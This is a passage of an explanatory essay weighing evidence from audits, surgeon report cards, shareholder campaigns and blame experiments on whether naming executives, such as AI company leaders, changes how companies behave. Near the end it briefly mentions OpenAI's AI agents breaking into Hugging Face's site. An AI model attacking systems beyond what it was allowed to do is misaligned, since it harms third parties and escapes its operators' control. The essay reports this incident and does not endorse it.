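The rule probably prevented about one error per 100 audits. Errors fell by three per 100 after it took effect, but two of those would probably have disappeared anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Researchers cannot check that directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

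*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the American rule, using about 2,200 to 3,200 companies, depending on the measure. Chan Li had also co-written the British study, so any difference between the two is unlikely to be due merely to researchers' opposing views of the policy. The team needed companies that the rule did not affect, and found two groups. Companies in the first had already published recordings or transcripts of their annual meetings that identified the audit partner. Those in the second had audit reports signed in the seven months before the rule took effect.

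Like Burke and her co-authors, they found improvements on some measures when they compared only before and after, but most of these disappeared once they subtracted the trend. On eight of nine measures of quality, audits with newly named partners did not change significantly more than the others. On the ninth, companies in the affected group became quicker to report bad news in their earnings, relative to good news. Audit fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had already identified their partners, but not compared with the second group.

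A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance if the sample is too small, so Cunningham and her co-authors reported how large an effect their data could have missed. For discretionary accruals, a measure much like the one in the British study, the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The British estimate was a fall of 0.041. On that measure, the American rule probably had less than half the effect of the British one, and perhaps none.

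Their comparison groups have weaknesses. A partner introduced at a shareholders' meeting is less exposed than one in a searchable public database, and partners in the second group knew the rule would apply to them a year later. If they had become more careful in advance, the study would understate the effect. The team tested for such early changes, used British companies as a third comparison group, and tried more than 20 other variations without changing the overall result.

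One year may also be too short. John and Liu (2021), in *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?*, followed the American rule for up to three years. They too found some gains in a simple comparison, but when they used British companies as a control, their results were consistent with the rule having no effect. They still concluded that the rule was likely to improve audits, a stronger claim than the comparison with British companies supports.

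### Why Britain and America may differ

British audit partners sign the report that investors read, while American audit partners are named on a separate form that few investors may open. Supporters of the British approach think that signing makes people feel responsible. If they are right, whoever approves a model's release should sign the developer's safety report, because being named in a separate filing would do much less to make that person feel responsible.

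Dutch audit partners also had to sign their reports, but *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) detected no substantial change in audit quality. The study compared the Netherlands before and after its signature rule, and with Britain, which did not adopt one at the same time.

The American partners also had less room to improve. They already faced inspections by the PCAOB, personal penalties and a greater risk of lawsuits than partners in Britain, where investors could not bring class actions. Cunningham and her co-authors found some evidence that newly named partners tightened their audits of clients with weak internal controls or a high risk of litigation, the clients most likely to get a partner into trouble. The pattern appeared in only some of their measures of audit quality.

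The British rule also took effect during a financial crisis. Comparing Britain with other countries removes the crisis's effects only if the crisis changed accounts in those countries the same way it did in Britain, which it may not have.

Investors seem to have expected more from the American rule than it delivered. *Investor reaction to the audit engagement partner disclosure rule* examined 33 events before the rule's adoption and found that share prices rose when adoption became more likely. But *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) recounts that researchers found no significant market reaction to the forms once they began to appear. Van Erp's account of shaming would predict a weak effect here, because publishing a name does little if the audience does not notice it.

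The audit studies found a clear improvement in Britain but little or none in the Netherlands and the United States. They test something milder than personalised blame, because the rules name every partner without accusing any. The studies are most relevant to proposals that a senior officer certify a model's safety, and they suggest expecting only modest effects at a developer whose leaders already face lawsuits and constant press attention.

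### Surgeons' death rates

Naming is harsher for surgeons, because the published figure is the share of their patients who died. In 1989, New York became the first American state to require public reporting of heart surgery results, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026). The state at first published figures for hospitals, but the newspaper Newsday sued to obtain those for individual surgeons and printed them in 1991.

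*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan and colleagues, 1994) reported that deaths after bypass operations fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, after allowing for how ill the patients were. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality after Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali and colleagues, 1997) found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which had no public report cards like New York's. Heart surgery was getting safer anyway, so the report cards account for at most part of New York's improvement.

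Publishing individual surgeons' results may also have done harm. Surgeons can improve their figures by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. In *Public Reporting of Surgical Mortality*, Burack and colleagues (1999) surveyed New York's heart surgeons. Of those who replied, 62% said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day Surgical Mortality Metric* also describes surgeons refusing to treat such patients after the state released individual results.

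Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on both surgeons and hospitals, with those in other states. They found that bypass surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients fared worse. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes their evidence that average mortality rose by about 0.45 percentage points as statistically marginal. The evidence for the shift in who received surgery is stronger. Because the report cards covered hospitals as well as surgeons, the study cannot show how much of the harm came from naming individuals.

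England had a better experience after the National Health Service began publishing results for individual surgeons in several specialties, including bowel surgery, in 2013. *Effect of public reporting of surgeons' outcomes on patient selection* (Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2018) covered 111,431 people diagnosed with bowel cancer between April 2011 and March 2015. About 63% had a planned major operation both before and after publication began, so surgeons do not seem to have turned more patients away. The expected death rate within 90 days of planned surgery, given how ill the patients were, stayed at 2.7%. The actual rate fell from 2.8% to 2.1%, a steeper fall than the existing trend would explain.

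This study had no comparison group of unnamed surgeons. LSHTM's *No evidence of 'gaming' following publication of patient death rates*, an announcement from the university where several of the researchers worked, notes that the study cannot establish cause and that data quality may have changed over time. Hospitals could have improved care in 2013 for other reasons. Still, if surgeons had responded mainly by avoiding risky patients, the patients who had surgery should have been healthier on average, and they were not.

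*No evidence of 'gaming' after death rates for bowel surgeons published* (Medical Xpress, 2018) quotes the researchers as saying that only the entire clinical team could have achieved the improvement, which complicates the case for naming one person. But surgeons may have pressed anaesthetists, nurses and managers to do better because their own names were on the results. A chief executive who feared for his reputation might likewise press his safety teams, and he has more authority over them than a surgeon has over a hospital.

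Publishing a surgeon's name can also hide the hospital's failures. A patient may die after a well-performed operation because the ward was short of nurses and nobody noticed an infection. That death counts against the surgeon in the published figures, which don't mention the manager who cut the staff. Leivaditis and colleagues therefore favour shared accountability and expert interpretation over figures that serve mainly to punish.

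Chance is another problem. Suppose a surgeon performs 50 operations a year and each patient has a 2% risk of death. On average, one patient a year will die, but about 8% of such surgeons will have three or more deaths in a given year through bad luck alone. A surgeon whose patients face twice that risk still has about a 13% chance of a year without a death. Britain's heart surgeons were cautious about this in a 2003 national report. *Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* explains that the report stated only whether each surgeon's death rate fell within a very wide band around the national average. The Guardian then used freedom of information law to obtain and publish surgeons' individual figures.

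An AI executive approves only a handful of major models a year, so a count of failures is even weaker evidence about them than about a surgeon. Critics need evidence about the particular decision. When a surgeon refuses a risky patient, the patient may die, whereas many critics would be delighted if a developer refused to release a risky model. The nearer equivalent of a surgeon's gaming would be a developer that avoided testing for a dangerous ability, or judged an unclear result as safe, because a bad result would be publicly linked to its chief executive. Karnofsky described a similar pressure at Anthropic under its old commitment to pause, although that commitment named nobody.

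### What blame does to the reporting of mistakes

An organisation can learn only from mistakes that people report. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors on eight nursing units in two American hospitals. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors but found that they recorded more. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, then interviewed and observed the staff. Nurses on units with high recorded rates talked openly about errors and expected their managers to help, while nurses on some units with low rates feared punishment and kept quiet.

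The study covered only eight units and cannot show that the open ones were safer, but it does show that a low count of reported errors may reflect fear. A campaigner who compares developers by the number of incidents they disclose could therefore end up criticising the most honest one.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and protected them from punishment for incidents they reported, with exceptions such as gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year and filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. Denmark had also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be attributed to the protection alone. Nor does the increase prove that flying became safer, though it gave the authorities far more near misses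 to learn from.

When a controller or nurse makes a mistake, usually no one else knows about it. But a chief executive's safety staff know when he has overruled them. Naming him need not silence them, and might even encourage them to speak, provided he cannot find out who spoke. Campaigns should therefore be slower to name an engineer who misconfigured a test than an executive who chose to ignore its results. The Danish exception for gross negligence rests on a similar distinction between honest mistakes and conduct that deserves punishment.

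Executives can also suppress reports to the outside world. The Australian government might never have learned of the intrusion into its health statistics if OpenAI had not reported it. If critics attack the chief executive over every such disclosure, he has a reason to disclose less. Critics can reduce that incentive by criticizing executives personally only for concealment and delay.

### Directors whom shareholders named

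Company directors have more power than surgeons or audit partners, so they are a better comparison for the people who run AI developers. In 1992 the shareholder activist Robert Monks bought a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal about Sears, then a struggling retailer that also owned large financial businesses. Under the heading "Non-performing assets", it showed the directors in silhouette and named each one. Monks had run for the board the year before and lost. A few months after the advertisement, Sears announced that it would dispose of most of its financial businesses and concentrate on its shops, much as he had urged.

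Skeel had this kind of shaming in mind when he argued that directors fear for their standing among their peers. But this is a single case with obvious rival explanations. Sears was losing customers to cheaper competitors, and large investors were demanding changes regardless of what Monks printed.

*Do Boards Pay Attention When Institutional Investor Activists "Just Vote No"?* (Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke, 2008) examines more than a hundred campaigns between 1990 and 2003 in which activists urged shareholders to withhold their votes from directors standing for re-election. Under the usual rules at the time, an unopposed director could keep the seat with a single vote. The campaigns could therefore embarrass directors but not remove them, so they isolate the effect of reputation unusually well.

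After the campaigns, companies' operating performance improved and boards forced out chief executives more often than expected, even after the researchers allowed for other events and the companies' characteristics. A forced departure is a level 4 change. Often, though, the directors whom activists had embarrassed kept their own jobs and dismissed the chief executive.

Activists had chosen companies that were performing badly, and some of those boards may already have been losing patience. AI developers also differ in who can remove whom. A campaign against Meta's directors would have little effect while Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but staff and investors brought him back. The study is encouraging for critics who name directors at a company where the board has more power than the chief executive, and much less so elsewhere.

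### Pay, tax and the price of giving way

Executives' pay should be one of the first things to change if hostile publicity moves them easily, because journalists name them and the figure is public. *The Power of the Pen and Executive Compensation* (Core, Guay and Larcker, 2008) examined more than 11,000 press articles from 1994 to 2002. Journalists chose their targets fairly well, as negative coverage was more closely related to excess pay, the amount above what a company's size and performance would predict, than to total pay. But the researchers found little evidence that companies responded by cutting the excess or replacing the chief executive.

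Kuhnen and Niessen (2012), in *Public Opinion and Executive Compensation*, found that after more negative press coverage, companies granted fewer stock options, which the press criticised most, but increased salary and other less controversial forms of pay. Total pay did not change, so a critic who looked only at options would have mistaken the result for a success. AI developers could likewise satisfy the wording of a complaint without fixing the problem, for example by publishing a safety report with nothing useful in it.

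Some executives may not mind the criticism. Van Erp notes that directors and executives may see very high pay as a sign of status even while the public condemns it.

In an experiment described by van Erp, Perez-Truglia and Troiano sent letters to people in three American states who owed tax, telling them that their names and debts were on a public list. Some letters added that the researchers would send this information to the recipient's neighbours unless the debt was paid. The threat led people who owed up to $2,500 to pay, but had no such effect on those who owed more. The researchers suggested that those debtors could not pay or that avoiding embarrassment was not worth that much money to them.

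This experiment is stronger evidence than most studies of publicity because the researchers controlled who received the threat. An indebted householder is in a very different position from the head of an AI company, but the result fits what happened at OpenAI, where the concessions that named executives made to staff required little of them.

Publishing names can change conduct a little even without accusing anyone, as happened in Norway. Tax records there had long been public, but in 2001 the government made them searchable online. Business owners' reported income rose by 3% on average, and compliance improved more in places where paper lists had not already circulated widely. That difference between places makes it less likely that a national trend explains the increase.

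### When only the firm was named

Criticism of a company can also be costly. Cherwell's *Monetary effect of 'naming and shaming' campaigns on multinational companies* describes a study of mining companies that human rights groups and the press had linked to the killing of environmental activists. The study covered 354 killings over 20 years, most of them in the Philippines, Peru and Colombia. The companies' share prices fell after the reports, with larger losses between the fifth and tenth days and when there was less competing news. The researchers, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky, estimated the median loss of market value at more than $100 million.

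Investors may have feared lawsuits more than they disapproved of the killings, and the study measured share prices, not what the companies did next. A falling share price gives executives a reason to act, but they might spend money on lawyers and publicity, like the invented executive who deflected criticism.

Some studies measure conduct. Van Erp reports that Campa (2018) found that industrial plants whose toxic emissions appeared in newspapers cut them by 29% more than plants that received no coverage. Coverage may not have caused all of this difference, because journalists do not choose plants at random and a very dirty plant may have cheap ways to improve. Campa also found lower emissions at plants with more newspapers nearby, but only in industries that make consumer goods. That result is harder to explain by journalists' choice of stories. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to consumers,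 so it may be more exposed to pressure from news coverage than a developer that sells mainly to other businesses.

In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers fined more than a cut-off, which was about $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above the cut-off were much like those just below it, but usually only the first group received a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could therefore make a better comparison by looking at what happened around each group. Other workplaces within five kilometres of a publicised offender broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. According to van Erp, a press release affected these workplaces two to three times as much as an inspection of their own premises.

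The regulator achieved this without blaming an individual manager. Workers seem to have pressed employers to improve. After a press release, neighbouring employers improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where unions were weak. A report about one AI developer might similarly prompt employees at its rivals to ask whether the same thing could happen at their own company. That would explain how Anthropic staff reacted to the break-in at Hugging Face, which was OpenAI's failure, better than personal shame would.

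Criticism of a firm can also affect the people who run it even when they aren't named. According to van Erp's summary, Makkai and Braithwaite found that the prospect of a media scandal did not in itself deter Australian nursing home managers from breaking the law. Bad press mattered to the managers when it mattered to their colleagues, families, neighbours and friends, who already knew who ran the home. Most people who follow AI also know who runs OpenAI, so a story that blames only the company may embarrass Altman almost as much as one that names him.

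## Experiments on how people blame persons and organisations

Many readers already know who runs OpenAI, so news coverage cannot show what naming Altman adds, but experiments using invented stories about unknown companies can. In these vignette experiments, researchers write two or more versions of a short account of wrongdoing that differ in one detail, such as whether a person or a company did it. They randomly assign each reader a version and ask everyone the same questions. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference.

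Psychologists often report a difference like this as d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If readers of one version average 5.0, readers of the other average 4.6, and the standard deviation is 1.6, then d is 0.25, a small effect. A randomly chosen reader from the first group would then give a higher answer than one from the second about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions made no difference.

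Vignettes are less realistic than news coverage. Readers have nothing at stake, have never heard of the company, and answer within minutes.

### Companies with many parts

In *Ambiguous Actorhood*, Knight and Goldstein (2026) tested whether a complicated structure protects a company from blame. In March 2025, they gave 802 American adults a short news article linking Fincorp, an invented financial company, to illegal tax evasion through overseas havens. The tax evader was Fincorp itself in one version, its subsidiary in another, and in a third a joint venture with a complicated structure in which Fincorp took part.

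| Who evaded the tax | Blame for Fincorp (1–5) | Fincorp's control and planning (1–7) | Difficulty of telling who was responsible (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincorp | 4.62 | 6.48 | 2.18 |
| A subsidiary | 4.22 | 5.82 | 3.04 |
| A joint venture | 3.94 | 5.53 | 3.59 |

Blame for Fincorp was about 15% lower in the joint venture version than when Fincorp acted alone. (The paper gives 17.3% because it divides by the lower score.) Readers did not shift the difference to the other companies. They gave the subsidiary a blame score of 4.31 and the other companies in the joint venture 3.94 or less, so every company in the complicated versions received less blame than Fincorp did on its own. Readers also rated the tax evasion itself as slightly less serious when a joint venture was responsible, although the researchers had not predicted this and treat it as exploratory.

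Readers who learned that the tax authority was investigating Fincorp, and not its subsidiary or joint venture, still blamed Fincorp less than readers who thought it had acted alone. The difference was 0.35 points in the subsidiary version and 0.54 in the joint venture version.

Even the lowest score is close to the top of the scale, so a complicated structure reduced blame but left most of it in place. Tax evasion also has no obvious victim, and Knight and Goldstein expect structure to protect a company less when the harm is more concentrated and people are keener to find a guilty party, as they were after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. They also cite earlier studies in which simple outsourcing gave little protection, because the public tends to blame the buyer for what its supplier did.

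Several AI developers have layered structures. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's corporation, and Google DeepMind belongs to Google, which belongs to Alphabet. If the results carry over, a developer that hands its safety testing to one contractor should expect to take most of the blame for a missed danger. It might take less if a nonprofit board, a corporation, a cloud provider and several outside testers had all played a part. Critics could reduce this effect by explaining in a sentence who controlled the decision.

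Naming an executive might also help by giving readers one clear decision-maker, but this is a guess, because the researchers varied the company's structure and the target of the investigation, not whether the article named anyone. Well-informed audiences may also be harder to confuse. For example, congressional offices did not believe that Leading the Future was separate from OpenAI.

### Identified wrongdoers

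People who favour naming often assume that an audience gets angrier at a particular person than at an unknown one. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) found this effect in a game played for money. *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* (Blanke and Twardawski) describes the game. Players could share their money with a group, which benefited everyone, or keep it and profit at the others' expense. Those who had shared could then spend some of their own money to punish those who had not. The researchers identified only some of the selfish players before this punishment stage.

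Players punished identified offenders more than unidentified ones, although the identification revealed nothing meaningful about them. The players' self-reported anger partly explained the difference. Because punishing cost the players money, their choices are better evidence of a wish to punish than questionnaire answers.

But the people doing the punishing were also the offenders' victims. Blanke and Twardawski review several studies of uninvolved observers, and most of the results show more leniency towards identified offenders. Baron and Ritov expected people to want to punish identified offenders more, but found that they wanted to punish them less. Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found the same for minor offences such as littering. In a study of alleged sexual harassment, observers judged an identified man more favourably than an unidentified one and were less willing to support disciplinary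 action or criminal charges against him.

Kogut found that participants asked to take the victim's point of view wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one. Those asked to take the offender's point of view wanted to punish the identified offender less, and so did participants in a second study who received no such instruction.

Blanke and Twardawski suggest that victims focus on the harm, so an identifiable person gives them a target for their anger, whereas observers start to think about the offender's reasons and may feel some sympathy. Their paper is a plan for an experiment that would compare victims and observers directly, so it has no results of its own to support this explanation.

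Most people who read about an AI safety lapse are observers. Naming Altman could therefore further anger the families in Tumbler Ridge, or the former employees who stood to lose their equity, while making other readers more lenient. A campaign that needs broad public anger may get less of it if it tells readers a lot about the person it blames.

These findings apply less clearly to famous people. Researchers in this field usually identify an offender by giving a detail such as a name or a photograph, and participants have no earlier opinion of him. Readers already have opinions about Musk. Small and Loewenstein proposed that identifying someone strengthens whatever feelings people have towards him. If so, naming Musk would make his critics angrier and his supporters more protective.

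### A person or a company

Naming a person instead of a company may also make the same act look less bad. In *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals*, Jago and Pfeffer (2018) asked people to judge ten acts, including avoiding taxes and negligently polluting a stream. Some read that individuals had done these things, and others read that businesses had. Among 735 adults in six countries, people judged the acts slightly worse when businesses did them, with an average of 3.92 on a five-point scale against 3.72 for individuals (d = 0.26). The gap was larger among 129 students at an American university, at 3.80 against 3.45 (d = 0.57).

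Readers seem to assume that a company does more damage than an individual does. In a later experiment, 200 Americans read about acts of a stated size, such as dumping ten gallons of insecticide in a lake. They still estimated that the acts had harmed about 6.5 people on average when a business was responsible, and 5.7 when an individual was. They also thought businesses were more blameworthy in general.

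The difference shrank when the researchers supplied the facts. They told 301 Americans that either a man called Steve or an organisation called Stuza had used a pesticide that affected the neighbours, then added different details.

| What readers also learned | Organisation (1–7) | Person (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.30 | 3.66 |
| Only two people were affected | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| A supplier had sent the wrong pesticide | 2.32 | 1.85 |

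Neither of the two smaller gaps is statistically significant, but with only about 50 readers for each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. If the pattern holds, the choice between blaming a company and blaming a person matters most when critics are vague about the harm. It should matter less for complaints about Tumbler Ridge, where the victims are known, than for complaints that a developer has been careless about safety.

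The last experiment is the most relevant to campaigns because it measured whether people would punish the company. Jago and Pfeffer described five acts, such as storing customers' data improperly, to 176 community college students. They attributed each act either to a business or to one of its employees, and invited the students to sign what looked like a genuine petition to fine the business. The students signed in 77.5% of cases when the business had committed the act and 65.9% when an employee had. Attributing the act to an employee therefore reduced support for fining the company, even though the employee was presumably doing his job.

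Earlier studies disagree about whether people judge persons or organisations more harshly. Jago and Pfeffer cite Haran, who found that people tend to see a broken contract as a moral failing in a person but as a business decision in a company. They also cite Tyler and Mentovich, whose participants thought sex discrimination in hiring was worse when a single manager was responsible than when the organisation was. The kind of wrong probably matters. A broken safety commitment resembles a broken contract, so readers might judge an executive who personally made the promise more harshly than the company.

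Jago and Pfeffer's finding that people judge companies more harshly than individuals is compatible with Small and Loewenstein's result, because the studies made different comparisons. Small and Loewenstein compared an identified person with an unidentified one, while Jago and Pfeffer compared a person with an organisation. Suppose, with invented scores out of seven, that the victims of a lapse condemn an unidentified employee at 4, an identified employee at 5 and the company at 6. They condemn the employee more when he is identified, but they still condemn the company more than him.

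A campaigner deciding whether to write "OpenAI" or "Sam Altman" needs a third comparison, between a company and its chief executive. Steve's case involved no company, and the students' petition concerned ordinary employees. People may see a chief executive's decision as the company's own. If so, blaming him would not spare the company the way blaming an employee did.

### The chief executive's face

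*CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness* (Tang and Gray, 2018) builds on earlier findings that people think organisations can plan but can't feel. A fine may therefore leave the public unsatisfied, because nobody appears to suffer. Tang and Gray suggest that a visible chief executive makes the organisation seem able to suffer.

In one experiment, 200 people read about Wired Up, an invented technology firm, and saw a picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive. They then read that the firm had profited from child labour, and that angry people had insulted it on social media and sent threats containing the same picture crossed out. Participants who saw the chief executive were more satisfied with this punishment, averaging 3.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.79 for those who saw the headquarters (d = 0.35).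 The difference persisted in a second experiment with 300 people (d = 0.28), even though the threats went to the whole staff in the headquarters version and only to the chief executive in the chief executive version. A preregistered replication with 668 people found the same pattern.

In a further experiment, readers were more satisfied with the punishment when the article said the chief executive had deep emotions than when it described him as an empty shell.

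All the average satisfaction scores were below the middle of the scale, so showing the chief executive only made an unsatisfying punishment slightly less unsatisfying. The stories were about abuse and threats, and people may react differently to a fine or a dismissal. Tang and Gray also compare two real cases, but only anecdotally. The public seemed more satisfied when the drug company Valeant paid about $143 million and lost its chief executive than when Toyota paid $1.2 billion over defective cars.

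If the public accepts a much smaller fine when an executive is dismissed, naming him is risky for campaigners, because people who feel justice has been done may stop asking for the missing test results or the new safety rule. A company could then end a scandal with a resignation, without providing either. A campaign can guard against this by stating from the start which change in practice it wants and continuing to ask for it after the executive leaves.

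An apology is also more effective when it comes from a visible chief executive. Tang and Gray told 322 people that more than 30 customers had caught salmonella at a fictional restaurant. The restaurant's apology on social media appeared under the name of its chief executive, a server or the restaurant itself. Readers rated the chief executive's apology as the most sincere (4.80 out of 7, against 4.33 for the server's and 4.24 for the restaurant's) and were more willing to forgive after reading it. The chief executive and the server had the same photograph, so the difference between their results came from the job title.

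A second apology experiment, with 601 people and a more formal statement, found smaller advantages for the chief executive (d = 0.24 for sincerity and 0.28 for forgiveness). The researchers had planned for about 200 participants and added the rest after looking at the initial results, which makes a false positive more likely. It is therefore reassuring that the first experiment's results agree with these.

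Companies therefore have a reason to let the chief executive apologise, and critics who demand that apology may be helping the company recover. Altman's apology over Tumbler Ridge did not satisfy British Columbia's premier, but the premier was speaking for people who had suffered the harm and wanted more than an apology. An apology may also work less well when the person giving it is a suspected culprit. No one in the restaurant story had accused the chief executive of causing the poisoning, whereas British Columbia later accused Altman of overruling his staff.

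In the experiments reported in *Saving face?*, observers took a chief executive's smiling during a public apology as a sign of insincerity and lost confidence in the organisation.

### When a company blames its employee

Companies sometimes name a culprit themselves. Baghi and Antonetti (2024), in *Who can afford to blame?*, ran four experiments in which people read about a crisis and the company's response. They compared apologies with messages that shifted the blame to someone else, then asked participants whether they would buy from the company and whether they would speak badly of it.

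Shifting blame tended to work for small companies and for large companies with a good record of social responsibility, but it backfired for large companies without one. People who were very concerned about the crisis rejected attempts to shift blame.

The researchers limited their study to cases in which the person or firm blamed could reasonably bear much of the responsibility, so they dropped the word "scapegoating". According to earlier research that Baghi and Antonetti review, blame-shifting is more persuasive when responsibility is clear and the company gives specific details about the culprit. Many AI safety decisions pass through several teams, so responsibility will often be unclear.

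OpenAI is large, and people disagree sharply about its record. If it blamed a junior reviewer for the decision about Van Rootselaar's account, the people most concerned about AI safety would probably reject the explanation. Customers who had barely followed the case might accept it, and their spending matters more to the company. Campaigners' anger is therefore a poor guide to whether scapegoating has worked.

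Who names an employee may matter as much as whether the employee is named. In Jago and Pfeffer's petition experiment, readers became less willing to fine a business when a story reported that an employee had done wrong. When the company itself makes the accusation, readers can see that it has something to gain. Critics who publicise a junior culprit may therefore protect the company better than its own press office could. They can avoid this by also reporting who supervised the employee and which rule or staff shortage allowed the mistake.

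### From the audience to the executive

People can also blame the AI system itself, a possibility these experiments leave out. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a reporter could write that OpenAI's agents had attacked the site, that OpenAI had attacked it, or that OpenAI's leaders had failed to stop the agents. Knight and Goldstein's results suggest that an extra actor may reduce the blame each one receives. But an AI agent is not a subsidiary, and readers might regard it as a mere tool and blame the company in full. An experiment could test this by showing each version to a different group of readers and asking whom they would punish.

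Even that experiment would measure only the audience's reactions. Small and Loewenstein recorded what players spent on punishment, and Jago and Pfeffer counted signatures on a petition. Tang and Gray asked readers whether they were satisfied, and Baghi and Antonetti asked participants what they would buy. Most of these measures changed modestly, and none estimates the dollar cost of an executive's embarrassment, which the earlier worked example assumed to be $2.5 million.

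The experiments on blame described here measure observers' anger and their wish to punish, not whether the person or company they blame changes its conduct. In the experiment on American tax debtors, the researchers did check whether the people they threatened with exposure then paid. An equivalent study of managers might give volunteers a bonus and a safety problem that costs part of the bonus to fix. The researchers would criticise some volunteers by name and others only through their company, then record who paid for the repair.
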